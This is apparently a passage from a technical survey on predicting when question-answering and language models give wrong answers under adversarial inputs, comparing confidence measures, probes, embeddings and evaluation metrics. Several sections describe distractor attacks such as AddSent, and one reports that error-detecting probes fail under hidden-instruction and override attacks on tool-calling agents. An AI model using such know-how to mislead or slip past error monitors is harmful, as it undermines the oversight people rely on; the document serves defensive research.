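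Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, reworded the instructions but not the question, for example changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They tested ten confidence measures on eleven language models. The table gives results averaged over the models for three measures on two sets of factual questions, SciQ and PopQA. Sequence likelihood is a confidence computed from the probabilities of the reply's tokens. "Variation with wording" is the standard deviation of the confidence when different instructions led to the same answer. "Response to meaning" is how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

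| Measure | AUROC (SciQ / PopQA) | Variation with wording | Response to meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 / 0.84 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Stated percentage | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

The stated percentage varied least with the wording, largely because it hardly changes even when the model gives a different answer. It was also the worst of the three at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale whatever the model's accuracy. It also reports that the models' activations contain a good estimate of accuracy, but that the stated figure is almost unrelated to that estimate. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated percentages to a small set of internal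 components that respond to the answer the model has settled on, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

Clustered scores are also hard to use. Bakman and colleagues chose cut-offs meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share those cut-offs caught on other questions from the same dataset. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, cut-offs based on the model's stated percentage missed the target share by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for most other measures.

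A measure can also have a high AUROC even if it does not depend on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a predictor that used only the difficulty of each question, and its AUROC was 0.83. One real measure they tested, a probe of the model's activations at the end of the question, had an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA but did not respond at all to the meaning of the answer. Such a measure may be good at finding hard questions, but it would give "John Elway" and "Jeff Dean" the same confidence as answers to the same question. For distractor attacks, developers should therefore check both a measure's AUROC and whether it responds to changes in the answer.

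### Distractor passages

Extra passages do more harm than typing errors or reworded instructions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave language models a passage containing the right answer, alone or with two others. The extra passages were irrelevant, covered the same topic without answering the question, or supported a wrong answer. The table gives the AUROC of the stated percentage, averaged over four datasets. Each range covers the three positions of the passage containing the right answer.

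| Passages given | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 0.684 | 0.653 |
| With two irrelevant passages | 0.533–0.564 | 0.595–0.618 |
| With two on the same topic | 0.574–0.590 | 0.585–0.607 |
| With two supporting a wrong answer | 0.431–0.599 | 0.479–0.505 |

Passages on the same topic most resemble the Jeff Dean sentence, since they look relevant without contradicting the right answer. They lowered Llama's AUROC by about 0.1, and irrelevant passages lowered it slightly more. In both cases the models' average stated confidence rose, even though the added text did not help them answer.

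Passages supporting a wrong answer damaged ranking the most. One question asked for the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*. The right passage named Rigel VII, and the other two named Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama's response mentioned the conflict but gave Omicron Persei 8 as the answer, with a stated confidence of 80%. This is a harder test than an ordinary distractor because nothing in the text shows which passage is true. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, Llama's AUROC fell to 0.29 when the right passage came first, meaning its wrong answers usually had higher stated confidence than its right ones.

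Liu and colleagues also compared three measures on the same questions, with three passages each and a mixture of the kinds of noise. The stated percentage had an average AUROC between 0.605 and 0.730 across four models. P(True) did worse on every model, with an average between 0.434 and 0.592. Asking three times and averaging the percentages given with the most common answer helped only Llama, whose AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.648.

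This is the opposite of the result in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, where P(True) beat the stated percentage on both datasets in the table. The two studies used different prompts, and the models in *NOVA* all had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Misleading passages may also affect P(True) more than the stated percentage, because the model checks its answer against the same text. The best measure on clean questions may not be the best under attack, so developers need to compare measures on attacked questions with their own target model.

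Training can make stated percentages more useful. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 noisy examples, teaching them to judge the passages before stating their confidence. Llama's AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.751, but its accuracy fell by about five points. The other three models' AUROC rose less, and their accuracy improved slightly.

Added text can move two confidence measures in opposite directions. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) tests cases where giving a model retrieved documents should lower its uncertainty. On TriviaQA, one entropy score rose from 0.80 to 0.85, while a score that roughly counts the different meanings among sampled answers fell from 1.66 to 1.38. An error predictor could use both scores, and their disagreement might itself be informative. Bakman and colleagues found that averaging many measures worked better than the best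 single one on clean TriviaQA questions, but made little difference on GSM8K.

### Confidence that comes from memory

Language models can answer many questions without reading the passage, in which case their confidence may have little to do with its contents. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) tests this by giving models only one retrieved passage, which often lacks the necessary evidence, and using perplexity to detect answers that the passage does not support. In the two worst cases the AUROC was 0.285 and 0.200, so unsupported answers usually had higher confidence than supported ones. Adding a second passage restored good performance in both cases. The low AUROCs show that low perplexity is poor evidence that the model used the passage, but they do not directly measure error prediction, because an unsupported answer can still be correct.

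Memory can also override the wording of the question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" to questions that models had answered correctly, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated the old answer in 37 to 71% of cases. The six open models did so more often when they had been more confident in the original answer. Adding "not" changes the right answer, so this is not a perturbation in the usual sense, but an error predictor that relies on high confidence would miss many of these mistakes.

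### Using small perturbations to measure confidence

Developers can also alter a question and check whether the answer stays the same. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a harmless sentence before each question. For example, they put a remark about tourists at an ancient castle before a maths problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 replies to the original question and 30 to altered versions, then measured how much the two sets differed, with a smaller difference indicating higher confidence.

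Averaged over 16 models, this measure had the highest AUROC of the four on all six benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its AUROC was 0.823, compared with 0.792 for agreement among repeated replies, 0.773 for agreement across paraphrased questions and 0.490 for a stated percentage. On CommonsenseQA, the corresponding figures were 0.722, 0.643, 0.634 and 0.542. Paraphrasing the question did slightly worse than repeating it on every benchmark, perhaps because some paraphrases changed the meaning.

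The method needs 60 replies per question, and part of its advantage over simple agreement may come from having more replies to compare. It can also fail under attack, because adding the harmless sentence leaves the attacker's text in the input. If the Jeff Dean sentence misleads the model every time, all 60 replies will be "Jeff Dean" and the measured confidence will be close to its maximum.

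## Choosing input features to add to confidence

When a model is highly confident in a wrong answer such as "Jeff Dean", its confidence does not help detect the error, but other information might. For example, the answer may come from an odd part of the passage, or the model may have answered without using "Super Bowl XXXIII" from the question. Features that capture such information require different amounts of access to the target model.

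| Feature | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Lengths, question type, kinds of word | The text of the question, passage and answer |
| Top five probabilities | The probabilities of several candidate answers |
| Word reliance, measured with LIME | Probabilities for about 2,000 altered copies of each question |
| Embeddings | The model's internal vectors, or those of another language model |
| Gradients | The model's parameters and a further computation for each answer |
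| Hidden states | The model's internal activations |

### Lengths, question type and the top five probabilities

Longer passages contain more phrases the model could wrongly choose. A fifteen-word answer to a "who" question is suspicious even if the model gives it a high probability. "Why" questions often need long answers, whose exact start and end are hard to get right. Wu and colleagues used question type and answer length in their 2021 study.

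The probabilities of the five best answers give the error predictor the margin between the top two and show whether one or several other answers are nearly as probable as the chosen one.

The five scores don't show whether the lower-ranked answers mean something different from the top one. If "John Elway" scores 0.5 and "Elway" scores 0.45, the model's uncertainty is only about where the name starts. *Towards Confident Machine Reading Comprehension* (Chakravarti and Sil, 2021) therefore also measures how much each lower-ranked answer overlaps with the top one.

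### The type of attack

An experimenter knows which attack altered each question and can give the attack type to the error predictor as a feature. This may help because attacks differ in how often they succeed and in how they affect the model's confidence. In the models that Wu and colleagues trained on perturbed text, for instance, word substitutions caused the most high-confidence errors. With attack type as a feature, the predictor can give high confidence less weight when words have been substituted.

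A deployed system has to guess the attack type from the text. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, sets two tasks of this kind. One is to detect whether a text contains an attack. The other, which the paper describes as much more difficult, is to choose the attack method from 12 classes. Both tasks assume a fixed list of known attacks, so a labeller trained this way can only label a new attack as a known one or as clean.

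A detector's guess about whether a question was attacked is a less useful feature when some of the guesses are wrong. Suppose half of the questions are clean and the question-answering model gets 20% of them wrong, while the other half are attacked and it gets 60% wrong. The true labels separate two groups whose error rates differ by 40 percentage points. If the detector labels about 80% of each half correctly, the model's error rate is 52% on the questions labeled as attacked and 28% on the rest, a difference of 24 points. A predictor trained on the true labels would rely too much on the detector's guesses. Developers can avoid this by training the predictor on those guesses instead.

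Some attacks leave signs that are easy to measure directly, such as Cyrillic letters inside English words or a high share of misspellings, but a grammatical distractor does not.

Attack success also depends on the target model. *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data* (Dang, Le and Le, 2024) predicts the average success rate of four attacks on a text classifier from 13 features of its training data, including the number of different words, the number of classes and how far apart the classes lie. The predictions were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points for BERT and 2.5 for RoBERTa, and by about 4.5 for both on datasets the predictor had not seen. The method is 30 to 193 times faster than fine-tuning a model and attacking it. It could help a developer choose training data, but it gives only one number per model, so it could not identify which answers are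 wrong.

### Measuring which words the model relied on

Ye and Durrett tested whether an error predictor could use the words that influenced an answer. They measured each word's influence with LIME, a method that explains a model's output without access to its internals.

For each question, LIME makes copies of the question and passage with different words masked. Ye and Durrett used 2,048 copies. The target model processes each copy, and LIME records its score for the original answer. It then fits a linear model that predicts this score from the words that remain:

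*g*(*z*) = *φ*₀ + Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is masked. The fit minimises the squared difference between *g*(*z*) and the target model's score, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. A penalty discourages very large word weights. The resulting weight *φ*ᵢ estimates how much word *i* adds to the score for the answer.

Suppose masking "quarterback" in the Elway question lowers the score for "Jeff Dean" from 0.9 to 0.5, while masking "XXXIII" lowers it only to 0.88. Ignoring interactions between words, the weights of these two are about 0.4 and 0.02. The score depends heavily on the job and very little on the number of the game, which is one of the details that should have ruled out the distractor.

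The weight of "XXXIII" is no use for a question about chemistry, so Ye and Durrett added up the weights by kind of word. If "Super", "Bowl" and "XXXIII" have weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, the feature for proper nouns in the question is 0.05. In general, the feature for a class of words *v* is:

*F*(*v*) = sum of *φ*ᵢ over all words *i* in class *v*

There were 163 features in all. Of these, 78 used LIME weights: one for each of 25 parts of speech in the question, the passage and the answer, plus a total for each of the three. Another 78 described the same classes of words without the LIME weights. The remaining seven were the top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer.

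The target model was RoBERTa, trained on clean SQuAD questions. It answered 85.5% of clean questions exactly right, but only 62.1% of those in SQuAD-Adv, the set altered by AddSent. Ye and Durrett trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 500 attacked questions and tested it on the rest. They averaged the results over 20 random splits.

| Features | Accuracy | Area under coverage-F1 curve | F1, top quarter | F1, top half | F1, top three quarters |
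|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb alone | 62.6 | 70.9 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 70.4 |
| Lengths and top five probabilities | 63.2 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| The same, plus word classes | 63.6 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 76.1 | 71.7 |
| The same, plus LIME weights | 70.3 | 83.9 | 92.3 | 84.2 | 75.9 |

Accuracy is how often the predictor correctly judged an answer to be right or wrong. For the other columns, Ye and Durrett ranked the answers from most to least trusted. The coverage-F1 curve plots RoBERTa's average F1 as it answers more of the questions, starting with those whose answers are most trusted.

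MaxProb barely ranked these answers by correctness. RoBERTa's F1 was 72.4 on the quarter with the highest MaxProb, 70.4 on the top three quarters and 68.0 on the whole set. MaxProb's accuracy at predicting errors was also unimpressive, because predicting that every answer was right would have scored about 62.1.

A random ranking would have an area under the curve of about 68, which is RoBERTa's overall F1, and a perfect ranking would have about 94 if every answer were simply right or wrong. MaxProb covers roughly a tenth of the gap between the two, the lengths and top five probabilities cover a third, and the full set with LIME covers three fifths.

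The LIME weights account for most of the gain in accuracy. They added 6.7 points over the word classes alone, with a standard deviation of 1.6 across the splits. They also reduced the amount of training data needed. The full feature set had an area of 78.7 with 100 training questions, higher than the 77.4 that the set without LIME reached with 500. SHAP, a similar method that weights the masked copies differently, did almost as well, with an accuracy of 69.3 and an area of 82.9.

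The most important feature was the total weight of proper nouns in the question. AddSent changes names to make its distractors, so a model that relies on the names in the question is more likely to reject the false sentence. The result is therefore rather specific to AddSent. On clean questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, LIME weights raised the area by only 1.1 and 1.6 points over word classes, compared with 6.4 on SQuAD-Adv. A distractor that kept the names and changed a verb might make the proper-noun feature much less useful.

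LIME also requires about two million runs of the target model to check 1,000 answers, which is hard to justify when the model is a service that charges by the query.

Developers who can retrain the target model can defend against this attack better by fine-tuning it on attacked questions. When Ye and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same number of attacked questions, its exact-match score rose from 62.1 to 77.3. Its own MaxProb then gave an area of 92.7, partly because more of the answers were right. An error predictor is more useful when developers cannot change the model or need to catch the errors that remain after training.

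### Embeddings of the question and passage

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar texts tending to have similar numbers. An error predictor could use embeddings to recognise subjects the target model handles badly, or passages that share few words with the question. A few lengths and probabilities contain little of this information.

Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, averaged the target model's last-layer vectors for the question and passage tokens into one vector of 768 numbers. They gave this to a classifier made of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They compared the averaged vector with 17 features based on the work of Kamath and colleagues, including the top five probabilities and two lengths.

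On clean questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, accuracy was 58.2% with MaxProb, 62.6% with the 17 features, 65.8% with the embedding, and 67.4% with both the features and the embedding. Zhang and colleagues also translated each passage into another language and back, and adding the embedding of the resulting paraphrase raised accuracy to 69.2%.

The adversarial test used 2,000 AddSent questions. Coverage here is the share of questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right.

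| Features | Accuracy, trained on AddSent | Coverage | Accuracy, trained on other datasets | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 features | 52.4% | 25.4% | 52.4% | 24.7% |
| Embedding | 61.1% | 35.6% | 53.2% | 25.3% |
| Both | 61.4% | 35.8% | 53.8% | 26.8% |
| Both, plus paraphrased passage | 62.8% | 37.3% | 54.9% | 27.5% |

When the predictor was trained on AddSent questions, the full set of features beat the 17 features by 10.4 points. The gain was only 2.5 points when it was trained on six ordinary reading-comprehension datasets, despite having more examples. Embeddings therefore helped mainly when the predictor had already seen the attack. An accuracy of 54.9% is also too low to be of much practical value.

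Much of the embedding's benefit may come from information about the question rather than about the target model's state. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the target model's embedding with one from a general-purpose BERT, accuracy on the SQuAD and HotpotQA questions fell only from 65.8% to 63.5%. The BERT embedding still gave higher accuracy than MaxProb or the 17 features, and it required no access to the target model's internals.

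Embeddings can also let a predictor trained on a mixture of datasets learn which dataset a question comes from and predict that dataset's usual error rate. In a plot by Zhang and colleagues, SQuAD and HotpotQA questions formed almost separate groups, while right and wrong answers were much harder to separate. Predicting each dataset's usual error rate raises accuracy on the mixture but does not help an operator choose between two questions from the same dataset.

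### Gradients

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input changes slightly. Chakravarti and Sil used gradients in their error predictor, Mr.C. They treated the target model's chosen answer as correct and calculated its loss, which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability. They measured how sensitive the loss was to each question word's vector and summarised these values by their minimum, maximum, mean and skew.

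Large gradients can reveal parts of the question that do not fit the passage. In one example, the question was what government structure the Aztec and Inca had in common, but the passage described only the Inca. The target model, based on the language model ALBERT, answered "absolute monarchy" with a score of 0.94. Mr.C lowered the score to 0.41. A similar mismatch could expose an answer taken from a distractor, though Chakravarti and Sil tested ordinary datasets, not attacks.

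Mr.C combined the gradients with answer probabilities, the overlap between answers and the rarity of the question's words. It raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.850 on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. When the target model and Mr.C were trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.659. The mean gradient was the most influential feature in both tests.

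On SQuAD 2.0, Mr.C improved the overall AUROC by dealing better with questions that had no answer. On answerable questions, the AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.959. This matters for distractor attacks because the attacked questions remain answerable. When Chakravarti and Sil trained on Natural Questions, Mr.C raised the AUROC on answerable questions from 0.700 to 0.779 for long answers and from 0.825 to 0.852 for short ones.

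### Classifiers trained on hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers, each of which computes 3,584 numbers per token. The model eventually turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token, but some information about the question or the reliability of the answer may be lost in that step. A probe is trained to recover this information from the hidden states.

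To train a probe, developers save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token for each answer they have marked right or wrong. They usually rescale the numbers, then fit a classifier. The simplest kind, logistic regression, is linear:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* contains one learned weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can learn combinations of these numbers but can overfit more easily.

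The choice of token determines when the probe can run. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used the state after the model had read the question but before it began to reply. Its linear probes, trained on general trivia, also predicted success on other knowledge datasets and did better than the models' stated confidence. Distinguishing "Elway" from "Dean" requires a state from the answer itself, so these probes, like any forecast made before the answer, cannot do it.

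Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states differently in *LLM Microscope*. They converted each layer's state into probabilities for the next token (the logit lens) and measured where the chosen token ranked at each layer. A random forest could then use these ranks to separate answers that took the lead in an early layer from those that took it only at the end. On TriviaQA questions without passages, its accuracy for Llama 2 13B was 77.9%, compared with 59.9% for the model's stated confidence and 59.1% for the majority baseline. For Llama 3 8B, stated confidence was slightly more accurate, at 78.9% against 78.2%.

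A probe that predicts errors better than stated confidence may still add little to a good set of other features. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong baseline from the prompt, the reply, its length and format, token probabilities and agreement between repeated replies. They trained a separate logistic regression on each group of features and another to combine the scores. They then added a probe's score and measured the change in AUROC.

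| Task and model | Other features | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The recall task asked for the identifiers of cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses, and a reply was wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted wrong replies with an AUROC of 0.983, so hidden states could add little. Hidden states helped more on multiple-choice questions, but part of Llama's gain came from text that the other features did not include. The gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when those features covered Llama's full explanation as well as its chosen option.

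These tests used clean questions, but Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on clean data and tested them under attack. Their three models acted as agents that call software tools, and the probes predicted whether each call was wrong. The attacks included instructions hidden in data and attempts to override the system's instructions.

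For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.695 on clean tasks to 0.431 under the override attack, so it ranked correct calls as riskier than wrong ones more often than not. The entropy of the tokens in the call had an AUROC of 0.758 under the same attack. The probe's AUROC did not fall under the other two attacks (0.702 and 0.731). Entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for every model in every condition, but only the override differences for Qwen2.5-14B were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The probes had only 1,027 clean training records across the three models, which is few for inputs with thousands of numbers. They might have done better with a larger training set that included attacks.

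Training on altered text may not fully solve the problem. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in text with typing errors, unusual word order or translation into French or Spanish. They trained and tested each probe on the same kind of alteration, but the probes still got worse as the text became less like the models' training data. This suggests that the alterations weakened the information in the hidden states, so retraining could not recover all of it. On one set of simple statements, P(True) deteriorated faster than either the linear or the non-linear probe, so hidden states may still be the better choice for text with this kind of noise.

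### Newer features for language models

Developers of language-model systems now have alternatives to several of the features tested in 2021. When a service returns token probabilities but not hidden states, they can ask the model follow-up questions about its answer. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) uses the probability of "yes" after each question as a feature in a linear classifier. This extends P(True) from one question to many. Developers can ask the questions in parallel, so they need not add much delay, but a convincing distractor could affect all the features together.

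A second language model can replace hand-made text features and embeddings. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains one to predict whether a reply is correct from the question, the reply and the name of the model that wrote it. This needs only text and a record of past answers. The second model could detect that "Champ Bowl XXXIV" does not match the question, which is hard to express as a length or a word count. However, an attack that misleads the target model might also mislead the second model, especially if the two have similar weaknesses.

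Comparing a probe only with length and other simple features can exaggerate the value of access to the model's internals. In the test of unfinished reasoning described earlier, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that simple surface features had an AUROC of only 0.515, against 0.758 for hidden states. But across questions, a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

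The closest successors to word-reliance features are features computed from attribution graphs, which map how strongly each token influences others as the model produces an answer. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) feeds such features to boosted decision trees to predict whether a reasoning step is correct. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to questions with retrieved passages. Its features include the longest chain of influence, the number of connections per token and how much a single token dominates the graph.

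Guo and colleagues compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers by Llama-3-8B on each of three datasets. Correct answers tended to have longer chains and influence spread over more tokens. When the passages mixed useful and distracting text, wrong answers often showed weak influence from the question and strong influence from passages that matched it only superficially. Ye and Durrett's predictor used a similar sign when it gave most importance to the question's proper nouns. An attribution graph shows this influence in more detail than LIME does, but it requires access to the model's activations and additional trained components to interpret them, so users of most commercial models cannot build one.

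## Training the predictor, scoring it and setting a threshold

Once developers have chosen features, they train a classifier on a table with one row per marked answer and test it on new questions. They then choose a threshold. If an answer's predicted risk is above the threshold, the system withholds the answer or treats it differently.

### Choosing a classifier

Logistic regression, the linear classifier behind the simplest probes, is the easiest to inspect. If developers put the features on a common scale, they can interpret its weights directly. For example, a large positive weight on answer length means that longer answers raise the predicted risk of error. But logistic regression cannot learn that long answers are a warning sign for "who" questions and normal for "why" questions unless developers add a feature for each combination of question type and answer length.

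Random forests and boosted trees can learn combinations of features because each tree splits the answers by one feature after another. Boosted trees are often slightly more accurate but need more tuning and can overfit a small dataset. A fine-tuned language model needs no hand-made features.

| Predictor | Marked answers needed (rough guide) | What developers can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A few hundred, if there are few features | The size and direction of each weight |
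| Random forest | Hundreds to thousands | How much each feature contributes |
| Boosted trees | Usually thousands | How much each feature contributes |
| Fine-tuned language model | Usually thousands | Little, except by changing the input and watching the output |

Simple predictors can need little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results from a linear probe trained on 160 marked trivia answers, and 2,560 were enough to match a probe trained on 48,540. But adding more trivia did not help with other kinds of question, such as GSM8K maths problems, where the probe stayed near chance.

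The choice of classifier may matter little when the features are the same. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) compares classifiers that use a language model's reasoning to predict whether the model labelled a piece of classroom talk correctly. On 6,110 test examples, a random forest was right 81.1% of the time and logistic regression 78.7%.

The features matter more, especially on unfamiliar questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) predicted the errors of 15 language models on 16,108 questions. One predictor was a random forest that used 19 ratings of each question, such as how much logical reasoning it requires. The second was a random forest that used word embeddings of the question, and the third was a fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives AUROCs averaged over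 the target models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks | Training time per target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest with 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 | 4 seconds |
| Forest with embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 | 160 seconds |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 | 300 hours |

The fine-tuned model matched the ratings on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones, and the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. The training times do not include generating the ratings, which came from another language model. Zhou and colleagues did not test attacks, but a predictor that has learned surface features of its training text may also do worse on a new type of attack. In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) also got worse results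 from a fine-tuned BERT that read only the text than from a random forest that used lengths and probabilities.

Logistic regression or a small random forest is a sensible starting point. If the features include thousands of hidden-state values, developers also need to limit how complex the forest's trees can become. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu and colleagues limited trees to ten levels of splits when using hidden states, but set no limit for smaller sets of features.

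### Keeping all versions of a question together

A dataset of attacked questions contains each question several times. The Elway question, for example, might appear in one clean version and four attacked versions. If developers shuffle all the rows and put 80% in the training set, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four versions of a test row is in the training set. The predictor can then learn that the target model tends to fail on the passage about Manning and Elway, and score well on the test without learning anything that helps with new questions.

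*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measures the effect on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. For a Llama model, one error predictor had an AUROC of 0.765 when all questions about a person were on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when the split was random. Another predictor's AUROC rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. The random split therefore shrank the gap between the two predictors from 0.143 to 0.013.

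Leakage can also make scores too low. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained a probe on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Keeping both examples in the same set raised it to 56%. A clean question and its attacked version can form a similar pair, because the target model may answer the clean version correctly and the attacked version wrongly.

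Sometimes the split makes almost no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe that detects corrupted reasoning had an AUROC of 0.995 with an ordinary split and 0.996 when all variants of a problem were kept on the same side of the split. But developers can't tell in advance whether leakage will matter, and grouping the variants takes almost no effort.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a study of programs that judge whether replies are harmful, keeps all rows with the same question text in the same part of the data, regardless of the attack or which of 16 models replied. It also keeps the mix of labels similar in each part. This method is suitable here, but for SQuAD it is safer to group by article, because each article has about 200 questions and many share a passage. The 2021 study by Wu and colleagues used a shuffled split, so its scores may be affected.

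Grouping also matters for error bars. Answers to the same question are not independent, so five versions of 200 questions contain less information than 1,000 separate questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* therefore calculates confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of answers.

Developers need three separate groups of questions: one to train the predictor, one to set the threshold and one for the final test. None of the questions should come from the target model's training data, because the model probably makes unusually few errors on it.

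### Baselines

The simplest baseline is the majority baseline, which always predicts the more common outcome. If 82% of answers are right, predicting "right" every time is 82% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every answer the same risk.

The target model's confidence (MaxProb) is a stronger baseline. To make the comparison fair, developers should choose its cut-off using the same data that trains the error predictor. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 might do badly only because the model's probabilities are generally too high.

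When the data contain several attacks, an important baseline is to give every answer the usual error rate for its attack type. In the earlier example with equal numbers of clean and attacked questions, the error rates were 20% and 60%. Predicting "wrong" for all attacked questions and "right" for all clean ones is 70% accurate, compared with 60% for the majority baseline, and has an AUROC of 0.71. But this baseline cannot help an operator choose between two answers to attacked questions.

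An error predictor should beat all three baselines, and preferably also a simple combination of confidence and attack type. Developers should report its scores separately for each attack type, which removes the advantage of simply predicting more errors for the attacks that cause the most.

### Measures that mislead when errors are rare

| Measure | Definition | Problem when errors are rare |
|---|---|---|
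| Accuracy | Share of answers the predictor classifies correctly | A predictor that never flags anything scores very well |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers not flagged | Most flags can be false alarms even when the score is high |
| AUROC | Chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk than a random right one | Most flags can be false alarms even when the score is high |
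| Average precision | Average share of wrong answers among those ranked at least as risky as each wrong answer | Guessing scores about the error rate, so a low score can still be good |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | Average error rate among the answers kept, over all levels of coverage | It is low even if the ranking is random |
| Calibration error | Average gap between predicted and actual error rates | It can be near zero for a predictor that gives every answer the same risk |

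Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a predictor flags 80 of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, and if it outputs only a flag or no flag, its AUROC is 0.875. But it also flags 495 right answers, so only 14% of its flags are correct. Its accuracy is about 95%, below the 99% majority baseline of never flagging an answer. It could still be very useful to someone who has time to check the 575 flagged answers.

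Average precision reflects false alarms. To calculate it, developers rank the answers from most to least risky. At each wrong answer, they note what share of the answers so far are wrong, then average these shares. If the only three wrong answers rank first, second and fifth, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the average precision is 0.87. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) prefers the closely related area under the precision-recall curve to AUROC when one outcome is much more common.

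The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers the system keeps (the risk) against the share of questions it answers (the coverage). A smaller area under the curve is better. A random ranking of the answers has an expected area equal to the overall error rate, so an area of 0.01 is no better than chance if 1% of answers are wrong. Researchers often compare the area with that of a perfect ranking, which removes every wrong answer before any right one.

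For calibration error, developers sort the answers into bins by predicted risk. *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total:

calibration error = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |average predicted risk in bin *m* − actual error rate in bin *m*|

If 18% of the answers are wrong, a predictor that gives every answer an 18% risk of being wrong has no calibration error, but it does not help identify the wrong answers. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore reports calibration error alongside the calibration error of a constant prediction.

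Operators may want to set the threshold according to costs, which requires calibrated probabilities. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a reliable check by a person, it makes sense to check every answer whose risk is above 10%. When errors are rare, developers often give wrong answers extra weight in training so that both outcomes count equally, but this can distort the probabilities. If 18% of answers are wrong, logistic regression trained this way predicts a risk of about 50% for an answer whose true risk is 18%. The ranking may still be good, but developers need to recalibrate the probabilities on separate data.

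A predictor can get a high AUROC just by recognising difficult questions. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) therefore also reports a within-question AUROC, which compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. A predictor that gives every answer to a question the same risk scores 0.5 on this measure. Developers could compare answers to the clean and attacked versions of each question in the same way, using only questions with both right and wrong answers.

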